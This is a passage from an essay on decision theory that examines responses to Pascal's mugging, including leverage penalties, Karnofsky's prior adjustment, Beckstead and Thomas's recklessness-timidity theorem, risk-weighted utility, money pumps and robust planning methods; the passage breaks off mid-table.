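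The mugger has one more good argument. He asks you only to imagine the sky tearing open and to admit that you would then take him seriously. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a century of experience could never favour a hypothesis by more than 10 to the power of 10²⁶ to one. So if any experience could persuade you, your credence must already be at least about one in that number, far more than one in 3^^^3. Yudkowsky answers that if he saw such a thing, he would conclude that his original credence had been a mistake, rather than simply update on the evidence. But merely imagining it gives him no reason to think he was wrong. He admits that this makes his credences logically incoherent and thinks that is acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. That may well be right for people, but it means that his Pascal refuses partly because he is not an ideal maximiser of expected value.

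Kaas raises a problem that doesn't depend on miracles. The penalty relies on a theory about how to reason from one's own place in the world, and such theories are controversial. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the theory is wrong. His overall credence in the mugger's story is then at least a millionth of what it would have been without the penalty, so the mugger can offset the penalty by promising a million times as much. To keep the penalty's full protection, Pascal would need to be as sure of the theory as he is that the mugger is lying.

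### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, objects to using a rough estimate without combining it with what one already knew from everyday experience about how much good actions usually do. He does not object to maximising expected value.

One of his examples is a beer-ranking website that treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews with the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores about 3.97, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. The first beer may be just as good, but three reviews are weak evidence that it is so far above average.

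For charities and muggers, Karnofsky uses a version of this worked out by Dario Amodei. Suppose that, before hearing any estimate, you expect the value of an action to follow a bell curve (a *normal distribution*) with mean 0 and variance s². This is your *prior*. Someone then tells you that the action is worth X, but the estimate has an error whose standard deviation is kX. If k is 1, for example, the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The best combined estimate is an average of 0 and X in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

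adjusted value = X × s² / (s² + k²X²)

When X is small, the formula's result is close to X. The result peaks at s/(2k) when X = s/k, then falls roughly in proportion to 1/X. If s and k are both 1, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 10¹⁸ becomes 10⁻¹⁸. If s = 100 and k = 1, Pascal would give up his wallet for an estimate of 100 happy days, which the formula reduces to 50, but not for any estimate above about 10,000.

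Karnofsky contrasts this with the more common practice of multiplying the estimate by a small number for safety. Someone who assumes a 99.99 percent chance that the mugger's claim is worthless still values it at 0.0001X, which grows with X. Karnofsky's formula discounts larger claims more heavily because he assumes that the error grows in proportion to the estimate. If the error stayed the same size, the adjusted value would rise with X without limit. His assumption seems reasonable for a figure that a stranger has just made up.

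One of Russell's simpler models shows that correcting for one's own mistakes is not enough by itself to justify refusing the mugger. Half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. The mugger hears his guess and offers a reward that would be worth 1.5 wallets at those odds. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the offer is really worth about 0.75 wallets, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise so much more that the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets, so Pascal should pay the mugger who looks less honest. Russell's Pascal corrects his credence for error but has no prior about how large a reward anyone is likely to deliver, which Karnofsky's argument requires.

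Kaas objects to the prior. He calculates that on a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than a value at the mean, so Karnofsky's agent was practically certain from the start that nothing is worth that much. Kaas was defending charities that try to prevent human extinction, with funding from one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but his objection is strong regardless. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who noted that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A bell curve gives a charity less than one chance in 100 billion of being more than seven standard deviations above the median, so it practically rules out results that have already been achieved.

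Shulman also derived from the prior the absurd prediction that humanity is doomed. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some efforts to protect that future, such as tracking asteroids, are enormously valuable for their cost. But under the prior, almost certainly nothing is that valuable.

A prior with a *heavy tail* leaves more room for extreme values. Suppose that the probability of a value of at least X falls only as 1/√X. After hearing a rough estimate of X, you would still think the true value is near X with a probability roughly proportional to 1/√X. That possibility alone adds about √X to the adjusted value, which therefore keeps rising with X, so a large enough promise again justifies paying the mugger. Kaas notes that priors based on program length have tails of this kind. In the comments on the GiveWell post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that one should adjust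 estimates, but said that neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version is the right distribution for the mugger.

Karnofsky replied that most of his argument did not need a bell curve. He thought it depended mainly on whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and that any prior for which it does not would have strange implications. This is the same condition as in the table. His adjustment shows what happens if Pascal's credences meet the condition, but not that they should meet it.

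Experience can only partly justify Pascal in giving the mugger's promise a very low credence. If he has heard a thousand promises from strangers in alleys and all were false, he has good reason to give the next one a credence of around one in 1,000. Even a million false promises would not by themselves justify one in 10¹⁸. Kaas similarly points out that having seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere does not entitle you to odds of a million to one that the first swan you see in the southern hemisphere will be white. To justify a credence of 10⁻¹⁸, Pascal also needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, which he cannot infer from ordinary cases.

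Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and doubted that anyone could usefully apply it to real charities. Amodei's comment on the post compares working out explicit expected values to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. Both are close to Hilton's position that expected value is the criterion for a good decision, while other methods are the procedure for making one.

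### Refusing the mugger's question

Bostrom's mugger asked for Pascal's credence before naming the reward, and perhaps Pascal should not have answered. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal first tries to avoid answering. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise he might make, Pascal points out that the mugger might promise a round square chocolate cake. The mugger agrees to promise only what is possible. Pascal then offers a range, from one in 10 quadrillion down to just above zero, and the mugger presses him for the lowest figure. Pascal replies that for any figure he names, some promise will be so extravagant that the mugger is even less likely to keep it. He will give odds once he has heard the promise, and the mugger concedes that he can understand this.

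Pascal is right that he need not name a lowest credence, because there may not be one, just as the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has no smallest member. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* makes the stronger claim that no overall probability could exist, arguing that infinitely many nonzero probabilities must add up to either 1 or infinity. This is wrong, since 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on adds up to 1/2. Pascal can have an overall credence that the mugger will keep whatever promise he makes, but he should stop using it once he hears what the promise is.

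But the problem in Bostrom's dialogue is harder to avoid than this suggests, because it also concerns the single hypothesis that the mugger can grant any finite amount of utility and will keep his word. If this is true, he will deliver 10¹⁸ days as surely as ten. So even if Pascal doesn't reveal his credence in this hypothesis, a large enough promise will persuade him to hand over his wallet, unless he treats a larger promise as stronger evidence of a lie, in proportion to its size. Yet a stranger who promises 10⁴⁰ days is hardly 100 million times more suspicious than one who promises 10³², even though liars no doubt like large numbers.

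Refusing to answer keeps Pascal from committing himself too early, but he still needs a low enough credence when the offer comes. Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that an equally unlikely benefactor might reward him for turning the mugger down.

### When the odds are fixed

The devil's tickets state the odds and the reward, so Pascal has no question to refuse and no rough estimate to adjust. The influence penalty doesn't apply either, unless he doubts that the devil has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years to give, which he might well. At the end of Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal says that if he tossed even fifty heads in a row, he would worry that he was crazy or living in a faulty simulation before he got excited about his winnings. Real people may never face a tiny probability that they can take at face value. However, this is a reason to reject the stated odds, and it gives an agent who accepts them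 no reason to refuse the swap.

Only the limit on utility still works here. Suppose the person on the deathbed values x years by the formula given earlier, with a bound equal to 10¹⁵ years at full value. The fifty-thousandth ticket is then worth less than a millionth of the one certain year, so she will not swap that year for it. If the devil offers the tickets one at a time, she swaps eighteen times and ends up with a 98 percent chance of 10¹⁸ years. She refuses the nineteenth swap, which would multiply the years by ten but lower her chance of getting them by about a tenth of a percentage point.

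## The view that every general rule faces the problem

A limit on utility saves the person on her deathbed from ruin, but only by making her refuse a swap that looks excellent. A better rule would let her accept every swap that good without ending up with the fifty-thousandth ticket. Beckstead and Thomas prove that no rule can do both unless it ranks the tickets inconsistently. Because their proof does not use expected value, it is the best reason to doubt Hilton's view that the mugging is a problem only for people who rely on expected value.

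### The devil's deals

With each swap multiplying the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999, the devil's tickets change as follows.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99 percent |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under a half |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

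Almost anyone would move from the top row to the one below it, but almost nobody would move straight to the bottom row. As the online article *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out, the person who took all 50,000 swaps could have had ten billion years with a probability of over 0.99. She should clearly have stopped at some point. But the terms never change, so any reason to accept the 693rd swap seems to be an equally good reason to accept the 694th.

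Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. The best-known examples trade the quality of a life against its length, and one can suspect that quality drops sharply at some step, even if nobody can say which. Beckstead and Thomas instead trade probability against length. Probability has a well-understood numerical scale with no natural border between "high" and "low", so it is much harder to argue that one swap is worse than the others.

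### Recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity

The general result concerns any good that comes in finite but arbitrarily large amounts, such as years of happy life, lives saved or good lives created. In what follows, "x at p" means getting an amount x of the good with probability p, and otherwise getting nothing. Beckstead and Thomas define three features that a way of ranking such gambles can have:

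- *Recklessness*: for any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however tiny, there is a finite payoff y such that y at p is better than x for certain.
- *Timidity*: by any standard of what counts as a slight drop in probability, there is a finite payoff x, and a slight drop from p to q, such that x at p is no worse than y at q for every finite payoff y.
- *Non-transitivity*: there are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

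A reckless agent accepts that, for each probability, however small, some payoff would be large enough to justify the gamble, though she need not take every long shot. This is enough for the mugger to succeed, provided that Pascal's credence that the mugger will pay stays the same as the promised payoff grows.

The words "by any standard" make the definition of timidity stricter than it looks. Suppose someone refuses to give up 0.1 percent of her chance for any reward, but would give up 0.0001 percent for a large enough reward, wherever she started from. She isn't timid, because there is a standard of "slight" by which a large enough reward always makes up for a slight loss. The devil can still bring her down to the same tiny chance as everyone else, but he needs about a thousand times as many swaps.

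Recklessness and timidity apply to one kind of good at a time. Someone could be timid about extra years of her own life, perhaps because she thinks she would eventually tire of living, but reckless about saving other people's lives. She would refuse the devil's later tickets but might still pay a mugger who promised to save strangers.

### The proof

Beckstead and Thomas show that a ranking which is neither timid nor non-transitive must be reckless. The argument has four steps.

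1. Since the ranking is not timid, there is a standard of slightness by which a larger payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Let that standard be a drop of 0.1 percent, as in the devil's deals.
2. Take any payoff for certain, say one year of happy life, and any target probability, say Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶. A finite number of slight drops leads from certainty down to the target. Here it takes 36,823 of them, with the last one a little smaller than the rest.
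3. Make up for each drop in turn. Some payoff y₁ at 0.999 is better than the certain year, some payoff y₂ at 0.999² is better than y₁ at 0.999, and so on down to a final payoff y at 10⁻¹⁶.
4. Every gamble in this chain is better than the one before it, so by transitivity the last is better than the first. A chance of 10⁻¹⁶ of getting y is better than the certain year.

The same steps work for any other starting payoff and any other target, so the ranking is reckless.

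The second step needs a condition on what counts as a slight drop. If the standard became stricter as the probability approached one half, the drops might run from 3/4 to 5/8 to 9/16 and so on, coming ever closer to one half without reaching it. Beckstead and Thomas prevent this by requiring that, for every probability, the numbers that count as close to it include a small interval on both sides. Once the chain enters the interval around one half, one slight drop reaches one half exactly and another goes below it. More generally, the range from p to 1 is compact, which means here that a finite number of such intervals is enough to cover it.

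The proof assumes that some gambles are better than others, but not that payoffs have numerical values, and none of these steps multiplies a probability by a value. The payoffs y₁ and y₂ can be whatever the agent would accept, and need not grow by a factor of ten. It also doesn't matter whether the agent decides what to accept by intuition, with a checklist or through a committee.

That is awkward for Hilton, who hoped that an agent with many tools could use the others to overrule the expected value calculation. If Pascal can use his tools together to determine which of any two tickets is better, his verdicts form a ranking, and that ranking has one of the three features whether or not he ever calculates an expected value. He can avoid this only if his tools don't produce a general ranking. The Effective Altruism Forum post *puzzles for some* takes roughly this position, objecting that the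 paradox applies only to people already committed to the methods of decision theory.

The proof also constrains how gambles are ranked, which need not settle how to choose between them. Beckstead and Thomas do not commit to the view that one should always choose the better gamble, though they are inclined to think that one often should. The theorem therefore leaves room for a policy of refusing muggers, but if Pascal relied on that policy alone, he would concede most of what the mugger was arguing for.

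### Threats, and people who decline to compare

The argument also applies to threats. Suppose you hold a ticket with less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering. The devil offers to cut the suffering to a tenth if you let him raise the probability by about 0.1 percent of its current value. Each such bargain seems excellent, but after 50,000 of them you face a year of suffering for certain. An agent who prefers certain suffering to a tiny enough chance of far more is *negatively reckless*, while one who turns down such a bargain, however much suffering it would spare her, is *negatively timid*. Yudkowsky's mugger asks for only five dollars, which is much less than a year of suffering.

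Pascal does not avoid all this by saying that the two tickets cannot be compared. The definition of timidity requires only that x at p be "no worse" than y at q, and if the tickets are incomparable, neither is worse than the other. So if no increase in the reward would change his mind, he is timid about that swap.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, proposes a compromise between two views. A fanatic, in Tarsney's sense, thinks that rationality requires us to prefer the long shot once the prize is large enough. An anti-fanatic thinks that it sometimes requires us to prefer the sure thing however large the prize. Tarsney concludes that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should deny both requirements and allow agents to have no preference either way in some of these cases. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, again defends a middle position, on which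 rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. These positions are coherent and may well be the most sensible ones available, but they concern what rationality requires, and an agent who uses the freedom they allow still has a ranking. If that ranking is transitive and not reckless, it is timid, meaning that at some point along the chain of tickets no reward makes the next one better.

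### Where the familiar theories fall

If values have no upper limit, an agent who maximises expected value is reckless. For any guaranteed payoff x and any probability p, however small, there is a payoff y worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of getting y has a higher expected value than x.

An agent who maximises expected *utility* can be reckless or timid, depending on whether her utilities have a limit. If they do, she is timid. Once she has a chance at a payoff worth 99.9 percent of the limit, no larger payoff can make up for losing a thousandth of that chance. If only smaller drops in probability count as slight, the same thing happens closer to the limit, for instance at 99.9999 percent for drops of a millionth.

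Risk aversion alone does not put an upper limit on utility. Expected utility theory usually represents risk aversion by letting each extra unit of a good add less utility than the one before. Suppose Pascal's utility is the square root of the number of happy days. If his credence that the mugger will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶, he turns down the mugger's offer of 10¹⁸ days, which are worth only 10⁹ units to him, but he accepts any offer above 10³² days.

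Logarithms grow far more slowly, and they show that the problem doesn't depend on the factor of ten in the devil's deals. If the person on her deathbed has a utility that rises with the logarithm of the years, she stops after about a thousand swaps, because another factor of ten then adds too little utility to make up for the lower probability. But if the devil offers to square the number of years instead, each swap doubles her utility for the same small drop in probability. She starts swapping again and, like everyone else, ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous number of years.

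Many philosophers think expected utility theory misdescribes caution, because it treats a cautious person as someone who gets less out of large rewards. Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility theory, represents attitudes to risk separately from utilities. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates it with a man choosing between a start-up and a dull but secure job worth 4 units. The start-up has a probability of 0.2 of failing (1 unit), 0.5 of doing moderately well (4 units), 0.29 of doing very well (6 units) and 0.01 of doing amazingly well (7 units). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the secure job's 4, so a maximiser of expected utility prefers it.

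The same total can be built up from the bottom. The start-up guarantees 1 unit, gives an 80 percent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 percent chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1 percent chance of a final 1. Buchak's agent passes each of these probabilities through a risk function r before multiplying. The function describes how much the agent cares about benefits that arrive only in the luckier cases. For a cautious man with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth:

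1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) = 3.10 units, against 4 for the secure job.

He takes the job, although he values money, leisure and success exactly as the expected utility maximiser does.

This looks like just the theory Pascal needs, since it lets him say that a happy day is always worth a happy day and that he nevertheless dislikes long shots. But the mugger's offer has only two outcomes. Pascal is guaranteed nothing, which counts as 0 units, and has a probability p of gaining the whole reward y. Its risk-weighted value is therefore

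r(p) × u(y),

where u(y) is the utility of the reward. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this product can still grow as large as anyone likes if utility has no limit. With r(p) = p², Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ shrinks to 10⁻³², so the mugger's original 10¹⁸ days are now worth far less than the wallet. The mugger then promises 10³⁴ days, and the offer is worth 100 units again. A more cautious risk function raises the figure he has to name, but he can still name it.

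The one exception is an r that is zero for every probability below some level. Buchak's outline of the theory allows this, because it requires only that r never decrease as p rises. Pascal would then ignore the mugger altogether. This amounts to Nicolausian discounting, the policy of treating very small probabilities as zero, which is a form of timidity.

Buchak's kind of caution makes Pascal more vulnerable to the threat version. If refusing brings a disaster with probability p and otherwise leaves him no worse off, the disaster gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − p). For r(p) = p² and a tiny p, that is almost exactly 2p, twice the weight an expected utility maximiser would give it, so a threat half as large is enough to make the cautious Pascal pay. To resist threats, he would have to be inclined towards risk. With r(p) = √p, the disaster's weight falls to about p/2, but the same function gives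 a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a reward a weight of 10⁻⁸, which makes him much more vulnerable to offers.

The next table shows what the mugger must promise when Pascal's credence is fixed at 10⁻¹⁶ and the wallet is worth one happy day.

| How Pascal evaluates the offer | Feature | Happy days needed to outweigh the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, every day counting equally | Reckless | More than 10¹⁶ |
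| Expected utility, square root of days | Reckless | More than 10³² |
| Expected utility, logarithm of days (base 2, of days plus one) | Reckless | About 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ |
| Expected utility, with a limit of 10¹⁵ units | Timid | No number is enough |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p², every day counting equally | Reckless | More than 10³² |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p², with a limit of 10¹⁵ units | Timid | No number is enough |

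Even the figure for the logarithm is tiny compared with 3^^^^3. In the rows where Pascal is safe, the limit on utility is enough to protect him without the attitude to risk.

Someone may yet devise a better theory of risk, but the trilemma would apply to it too. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) objects that Buchak's agents can care whether they toss a coin between two options they like equally, and that neither her theory nor expected utility theory lets attitudes to risk vary with the stakes. An agent whose caution grew with the size of the prize might well refuse the mugger. But if her ranking is transitive and she always refuses tiny enough chances, she will refuse some slight drops in probability, however large the reward.

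### Giving up transitivity

The remaining possibility is to agree that every swap is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin has explored this view at length. It would let Pascal accept every step in the argument and still keep his wallet. In *Summary*, a short guide to Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis finds the view unattractive on its face and asks how the last ticket could fail to be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before.

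The standard argument for transitivity is that people whose preferences violate it can lose money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a candidate for a university post who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges him $20 for each switch, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B back to A. He ends up with the contract he started with and is $60 poorer.

A candidate who knows what the dean is planning can avoid this. He foresees that once he holds B he will pay to get A back, so he stops at C. The book therefore gives a version that also works on people with foresight, and the devil could use it. Suppose the person on her deathbed prefers each ticket to the one before, and the 700th is the first that she does not prefer to the certain year. She prefers ticket 699 to the year, ticket 700 to ticket 699, and, let us say, the year to ticket 700. The devil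 tells her his whole plan in advance:

- She can pay a small fee now to keep the year, and he will leave.
- If she declines, he will offer her ticket 700 for it.
- If she declines that as well, he will offer her ticket 699 for it, and then leave whatever she says.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take ticket 699 because she prefers it to the year. The middle offer is therefore a choice between tickets 700 and 699, and she would take ticket 700. That makes the opening offer a choice between ticket 700 and the year minus a small fee. She pays the fee, although she could have kept the year without paying by refusing all three offers.

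Philosophers dispute whether this proves her irrational. Some reply that a resolute person would decide at the start to say no three times and stick to it, and *Money-Pump Arguments* includes a chapter of replies to them. Mongin (2012) also points out, in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, that the classic money pump works only against people whose preferences run in a circle, and preferences can be non-transitive without doing so. If the person merely fails to prefer ticket 700 to the year, without preferring the year to it, she has no reason to pay the devil's fee. Mongin discusses Gustafsson's attempt to extend the argument to such people by offering them lotteries over the options, which needs a further principle about when one lottery is better than another.

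Someone with circular preferences faces a simpler difficulty if the devil lays all the tickets on the table and tells her to pick one. Each ticket is worse than the next, and the last is worse than the certain year. She cannot follow the ordinary advice to choose an option that no other option beats, because there isn't one. Pascal has only two options, so he wouldn't face this difficulty in the alley, but it makes non-transitivity a poor general guide to choice.

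Beckstead and Thomas set non-transitivity aside for most of their paper and are not inclined to accept it. But they say that becoming more confident in it is a fair reaction to their arguments, which raise new difficulties for recklessness and timidity but none for non-transitivity.

### What the theorem leaves open

In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, William MacAskill concluded from results of this kind that there is no good answer about what to do. He compared saving a life for certain with an absurdly small chance of producing a vast amount of value, and said that intuitively one should not take the chance. He then asked whether anyone could design a decision theory that avoids taking it without having other incredibly counterintuitive implications. "It turns out the answer is no, actually," he said, and added that "the philosophers have failed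 you". He did not conclude that one should pursue tiny chances.

MacAskill's "no" rests on a proof that every general ranking is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and on a judgement that each of these features is incredibly counterintuitive. People who accept the proof disagree about the judgement. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that recklessness is highly plausible compared with what avoiding it requires. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, rejects recklessness and reports that the case against it grows stronger on reflection. If either is right, there is an acceptable general ranking, and the theorem shows only what one must give up to get it.

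The theorem also doesn't settle whether Pascal should pay the mugger. If he is timid, he will still pay when his upper limit on value is too high. He will refuse, even if he is reckless, when his credence in the mugger's promise falls fast enough as the promised reward grows. The proof specifies the probabilities at every step, so it applies directly to the devil's tickets, but it applies to the mugger only once Pascal has decided how far to believe him.

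It also doesn't specify how timid a timid agent has to be. The person whose limit is 10¹⁵ units keeps swapping until she holds a ticket for 10¹⁸ years. Someone with a limit of a thousand units would start refusing at a million years, and someone with a limit of ten units would start at ten thousand years. All three are timid by the same definition, but only the last might ever notice it in an ordinary choice, such as one about medical treatment.

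## What robust planning methods tell you to do

Hilton recommended planning methods that need no forecasts, but he never worked out what they would have Pascal do. Beckstead and Thomas's proof doesn't settle this, because it shows only that any transitive ranking has some unwelcome feature. We can find out by writing down the mugger's proposal as a planner would, as a set of options and scenarios, and applying the methods to it. Under several of them, Pascal should pay, sometimes in response to a far smaller threat than it would take to persuade someone who maximises expected value.

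### A climate study at RAND

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000. RDM analysts use a computer to generate hundreds or thousands of possible futures, whereas scenario planners often write two or three by hand. The analysts then test each strategy in every future and look for strategies that do acceptably in most.

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) used this approach to study how governments should reduce carbon emissions. They first built a simulated world economy in which producers choose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. Producers are unsure how well a new technology will suit them until they have tried it or asked others who have. A new technology may also get cheaper as more producers use it. Early adopters may therefore benefit later ones, which is the main argument for a subsidy.

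Next, they chose three policies to compare. The first was a carbon tax that starts at $100 a ton and rises by 5 percent a year. The second was a subsidy that starts at 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology and ends when that technology takes half the market, or after 15 years if it hasn't reached a fifth. The third combined the two.

To build a set of futures, Robalino and Lempert gave each of the model's more than 40 parameters a plausible range instead of a probability distribution, because nobody has good estimates for many of them. A computer then searched for combinations that fitted the known facts. The model had to reproduce the energy market and the emissions of 1995, and no technology could grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market in under 20 years, since energy technologies had never spread that fast. The search produced 1,611 combinations and ruled out, for example,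 economies in which producers hardly cared about cost. Even so, annual emissions over the following century ranged from about one billion tons to more than 30 billion.

They chose the five parameters that mattered most and ran each policy across a grid of values for them. In each future, they calculated every policy's *regret*, the amount by which its result fell short of the best policy's result. They measured results by the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045. If the tax alone yielded 90 in some future and the combined policy yielded the best result, 93, the tax would have a regret of 3 and the combined policy a regret of 0.

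The tax alone did best in economies where producers had similar preferences, learned little from one another and saw little fall in prices. Where these effects were more than negligible, the combined policy did best. The subsidy alone was never a viable response. Robalino and Lempert did not say how likely each kind of economy was. Instead, they calculated that a policymaker would prefer the combined policy after putting the odds of more than negligible effects at about one to two. They also searched about 5,000 further combinations for cases that would overturn their conclusion and found only a few kinds, such as economies where producers learn nothing from each other.

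No single future could dominate this comparison, because world output in the best of the 1,611 futures was only about 11 percent higher than in the worst. In Pascal's mugging, a single outcome can dominate because the mugger chooses how large a payoff to promise.

Suppose a planner studies the policy of refusing muggers in the same way. The planner searches for counterexamples and soon finds a future in which the mugger is telling the truth, then calculates how probable that future must be to justify paying. If the planner loses 5 units by paying and N units by refusing an honest mugger, the threshold is 5/N, or five in a quintillion when N is 10¹⁸. A policymaker can judge whether odds of one to two are too high, but hardly anyone can judge whether five in a quintillion is. Comparing that figure with a credence also repeats the expected value calculation that Pascal began with.

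RDM researchers might not regard this as a failure. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote Lempert and colleagues as saying that RDM does not determine the best strategy, but leaves decision-makers with a small number of trade-offs to ponder. But Pascal has to decide how to respond to the mugger, so he needs a rule for choosing an action given a list of scenarios. Planners offer several such rules.

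### Maximin and minimax regret

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest. Neither rule uses probabilities. In the threat version, Pascal loses 5 units if he pays, whether or not the mugger is honest. If he refuses, he loses nothing if the mugger is lying and N units if the mugger is honest.

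| Threat | Mugger is lying | Mugger is honest | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | −N | −N | N − 5 |

If Pascal follows maximin, he compares a loss of 5 with a loss of N, and he pays. If he follows minimax regret, he compares a regret of 5 units for paying a liar with a regret of N − 5 units for refusing an honest mugger, and he pays whenever N is more than 10.

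This makes Pascal much easier to rob. When he maximised expected value with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger had to threaten a loss of more than 5 × 10¹⁶ units. Under maximin a threat of 6 units is enough, and under minimax regret a threat of 11, however little Pascal believes the story. The mugger could succeed by threatening to set Pascal's hat on fire by staring at it, as long as Pascal would mind losing the hat somewhat more than losing the money.

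In the offer version, the mugger promises N units if Pascal pays.

| Offer | Mugger is lying | Mugger is honest | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −5 | N − 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | N − 5 |

Under maximin, Pascal should now refuse, because only paying could leave him worse off. Under minimax regret, he should still pay, because the regrets have not changed. Regret depends only on the difference between the options' outcomes within each scenario, and if the mugger is honest, that difference is N − 5 whether he is handing out N units or taking them away. Someone who follows minimax regret must therefore treat an offer and a threat of equal size alike.

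Maximin supports refusing the offer, but it would also require the person on her deathbed to refuse even the first swap. The worst outcome of that swap is that she dies tonight, so she must keep her single year, even if the chance of failure were one in a googol. Minimax regret has the opposite effect. Suppose the devil offered her a straight choice between the year and the fifty-thousandth ticket. She would regret losing one year if she took the ticket and it failed, and nearly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years if she turned down a ticket that would have worked. She would therefore take the ticket, however small its chance of working.

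### Good enough in most scenarios

Researchers on deep uncertainty more often recommend *robust satisficing*, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it across the widest range of plausible circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose this in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as a standard of rational choice for cases where one cannot meaningfully specify probabilities.

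What Pascal should do then depends on what he considers good enough. With two scenarios, he can count those in which each option meets that standard.

| Good enough means | Threat | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Losing no more than 10 units | Pay (2 scenarios against 1) | Tie (2 each) |
| Losing nothing | Refuse (1 against 0) | Refuse (2 against 1) |
| Gaining at least 1 unit | Tie (0 each) | Pay (1 against 0) |

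This rule has one advantage over expected value: once N is large enough to cross the line, the mugger gains nothing by making it larger. But whether Pascal should refuse depends on his standard for an acceptable outcome, and a fairly ordinary standard requires him to pay. If he can easily absorb a loss of 10 units, paying is acceptable in both scenarios and refusing in only one, so he should pay however unlikely the second scenario is. In terms of his original credence, he spends 5 units to raise his chance of an acceptable outcome from 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ to 1.

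RDM analysts usually define "good enough" by regret instead. In the definition that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, a robust strategy has small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. They find no details in the RDM literature about how small the regret must be, and presume that decision-makers set the limit themselves. If Pascal counts a regret of up to 10 units as small, he should pay in both versions. If his limit is 1 unit, each option passes in only one scenario, so the method doesn't tell him whether to pay.

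A related method, *info-gap decision theory*, starts from the planner's best model of the situation. According to Ben-Haim in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, it measures a plan's robustness by how wrong the models can be while the plan still guarantees an acceptable outcome. He contrasts this with planning for the worst case, which makes sense when the planner can say how bad things could get. Info-gap is for cases where nobody can put a limit on the error.

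Pascal's best model is that the mugger is lying, so he would lose 5 by paying and nothing by refusing. Suppose he can accept a loss of up to 10. If both estimates could be wrong by the same amount, paying stops being acceptable once the error exceeds 5, while refusing stays acceptable up to an error of 10, so refusing is more robust. But if he is sure that he would lose exactly 5 by paying, no error about the mugger can make paying unacceptable, and paying is more robust. The result therefore depends on whether he allows that paying could have terrible consequences too.

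Ben-Haim accepts that the choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. In his main example, you should keep a familiar technology if it is good enough, and switch to a promising but much less certain new one if it clearly isn't. Likewise, someone who is content with what is in his wallet should keep it, while someone who will be ruined without a thousand units by morning might as well hand it over. Info-gap analysts also measure *opportuneness*, which is how wrong the models must be before a wonderful outcome becomes possible. Refusing the mugger's offer scores badly on that measure, since no error about his honesty could make refusing turn out wonderfully. Ben-Haim mostly uses opportuneness to support the robustness analysis, for instance to break a tie. A man who can afford to lose 10 units may face such a tie when the mugger makes his offer.

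### An opposite mugger

Pascal might also imagine an equally powerful stranger who disapproves of paying muggers and will inflict a loss of N units on anyone who does. Adding this scenario to the threat gives a new table.

| Threat, with an opposite mugger | Mugger is lying | Mugger is honest | Someone punishes payment | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −5 | −5 | −N − 5 | −N − 5 | N + 5 |
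| Refuse | 0 | −N | 0 | −N | N − 5 |

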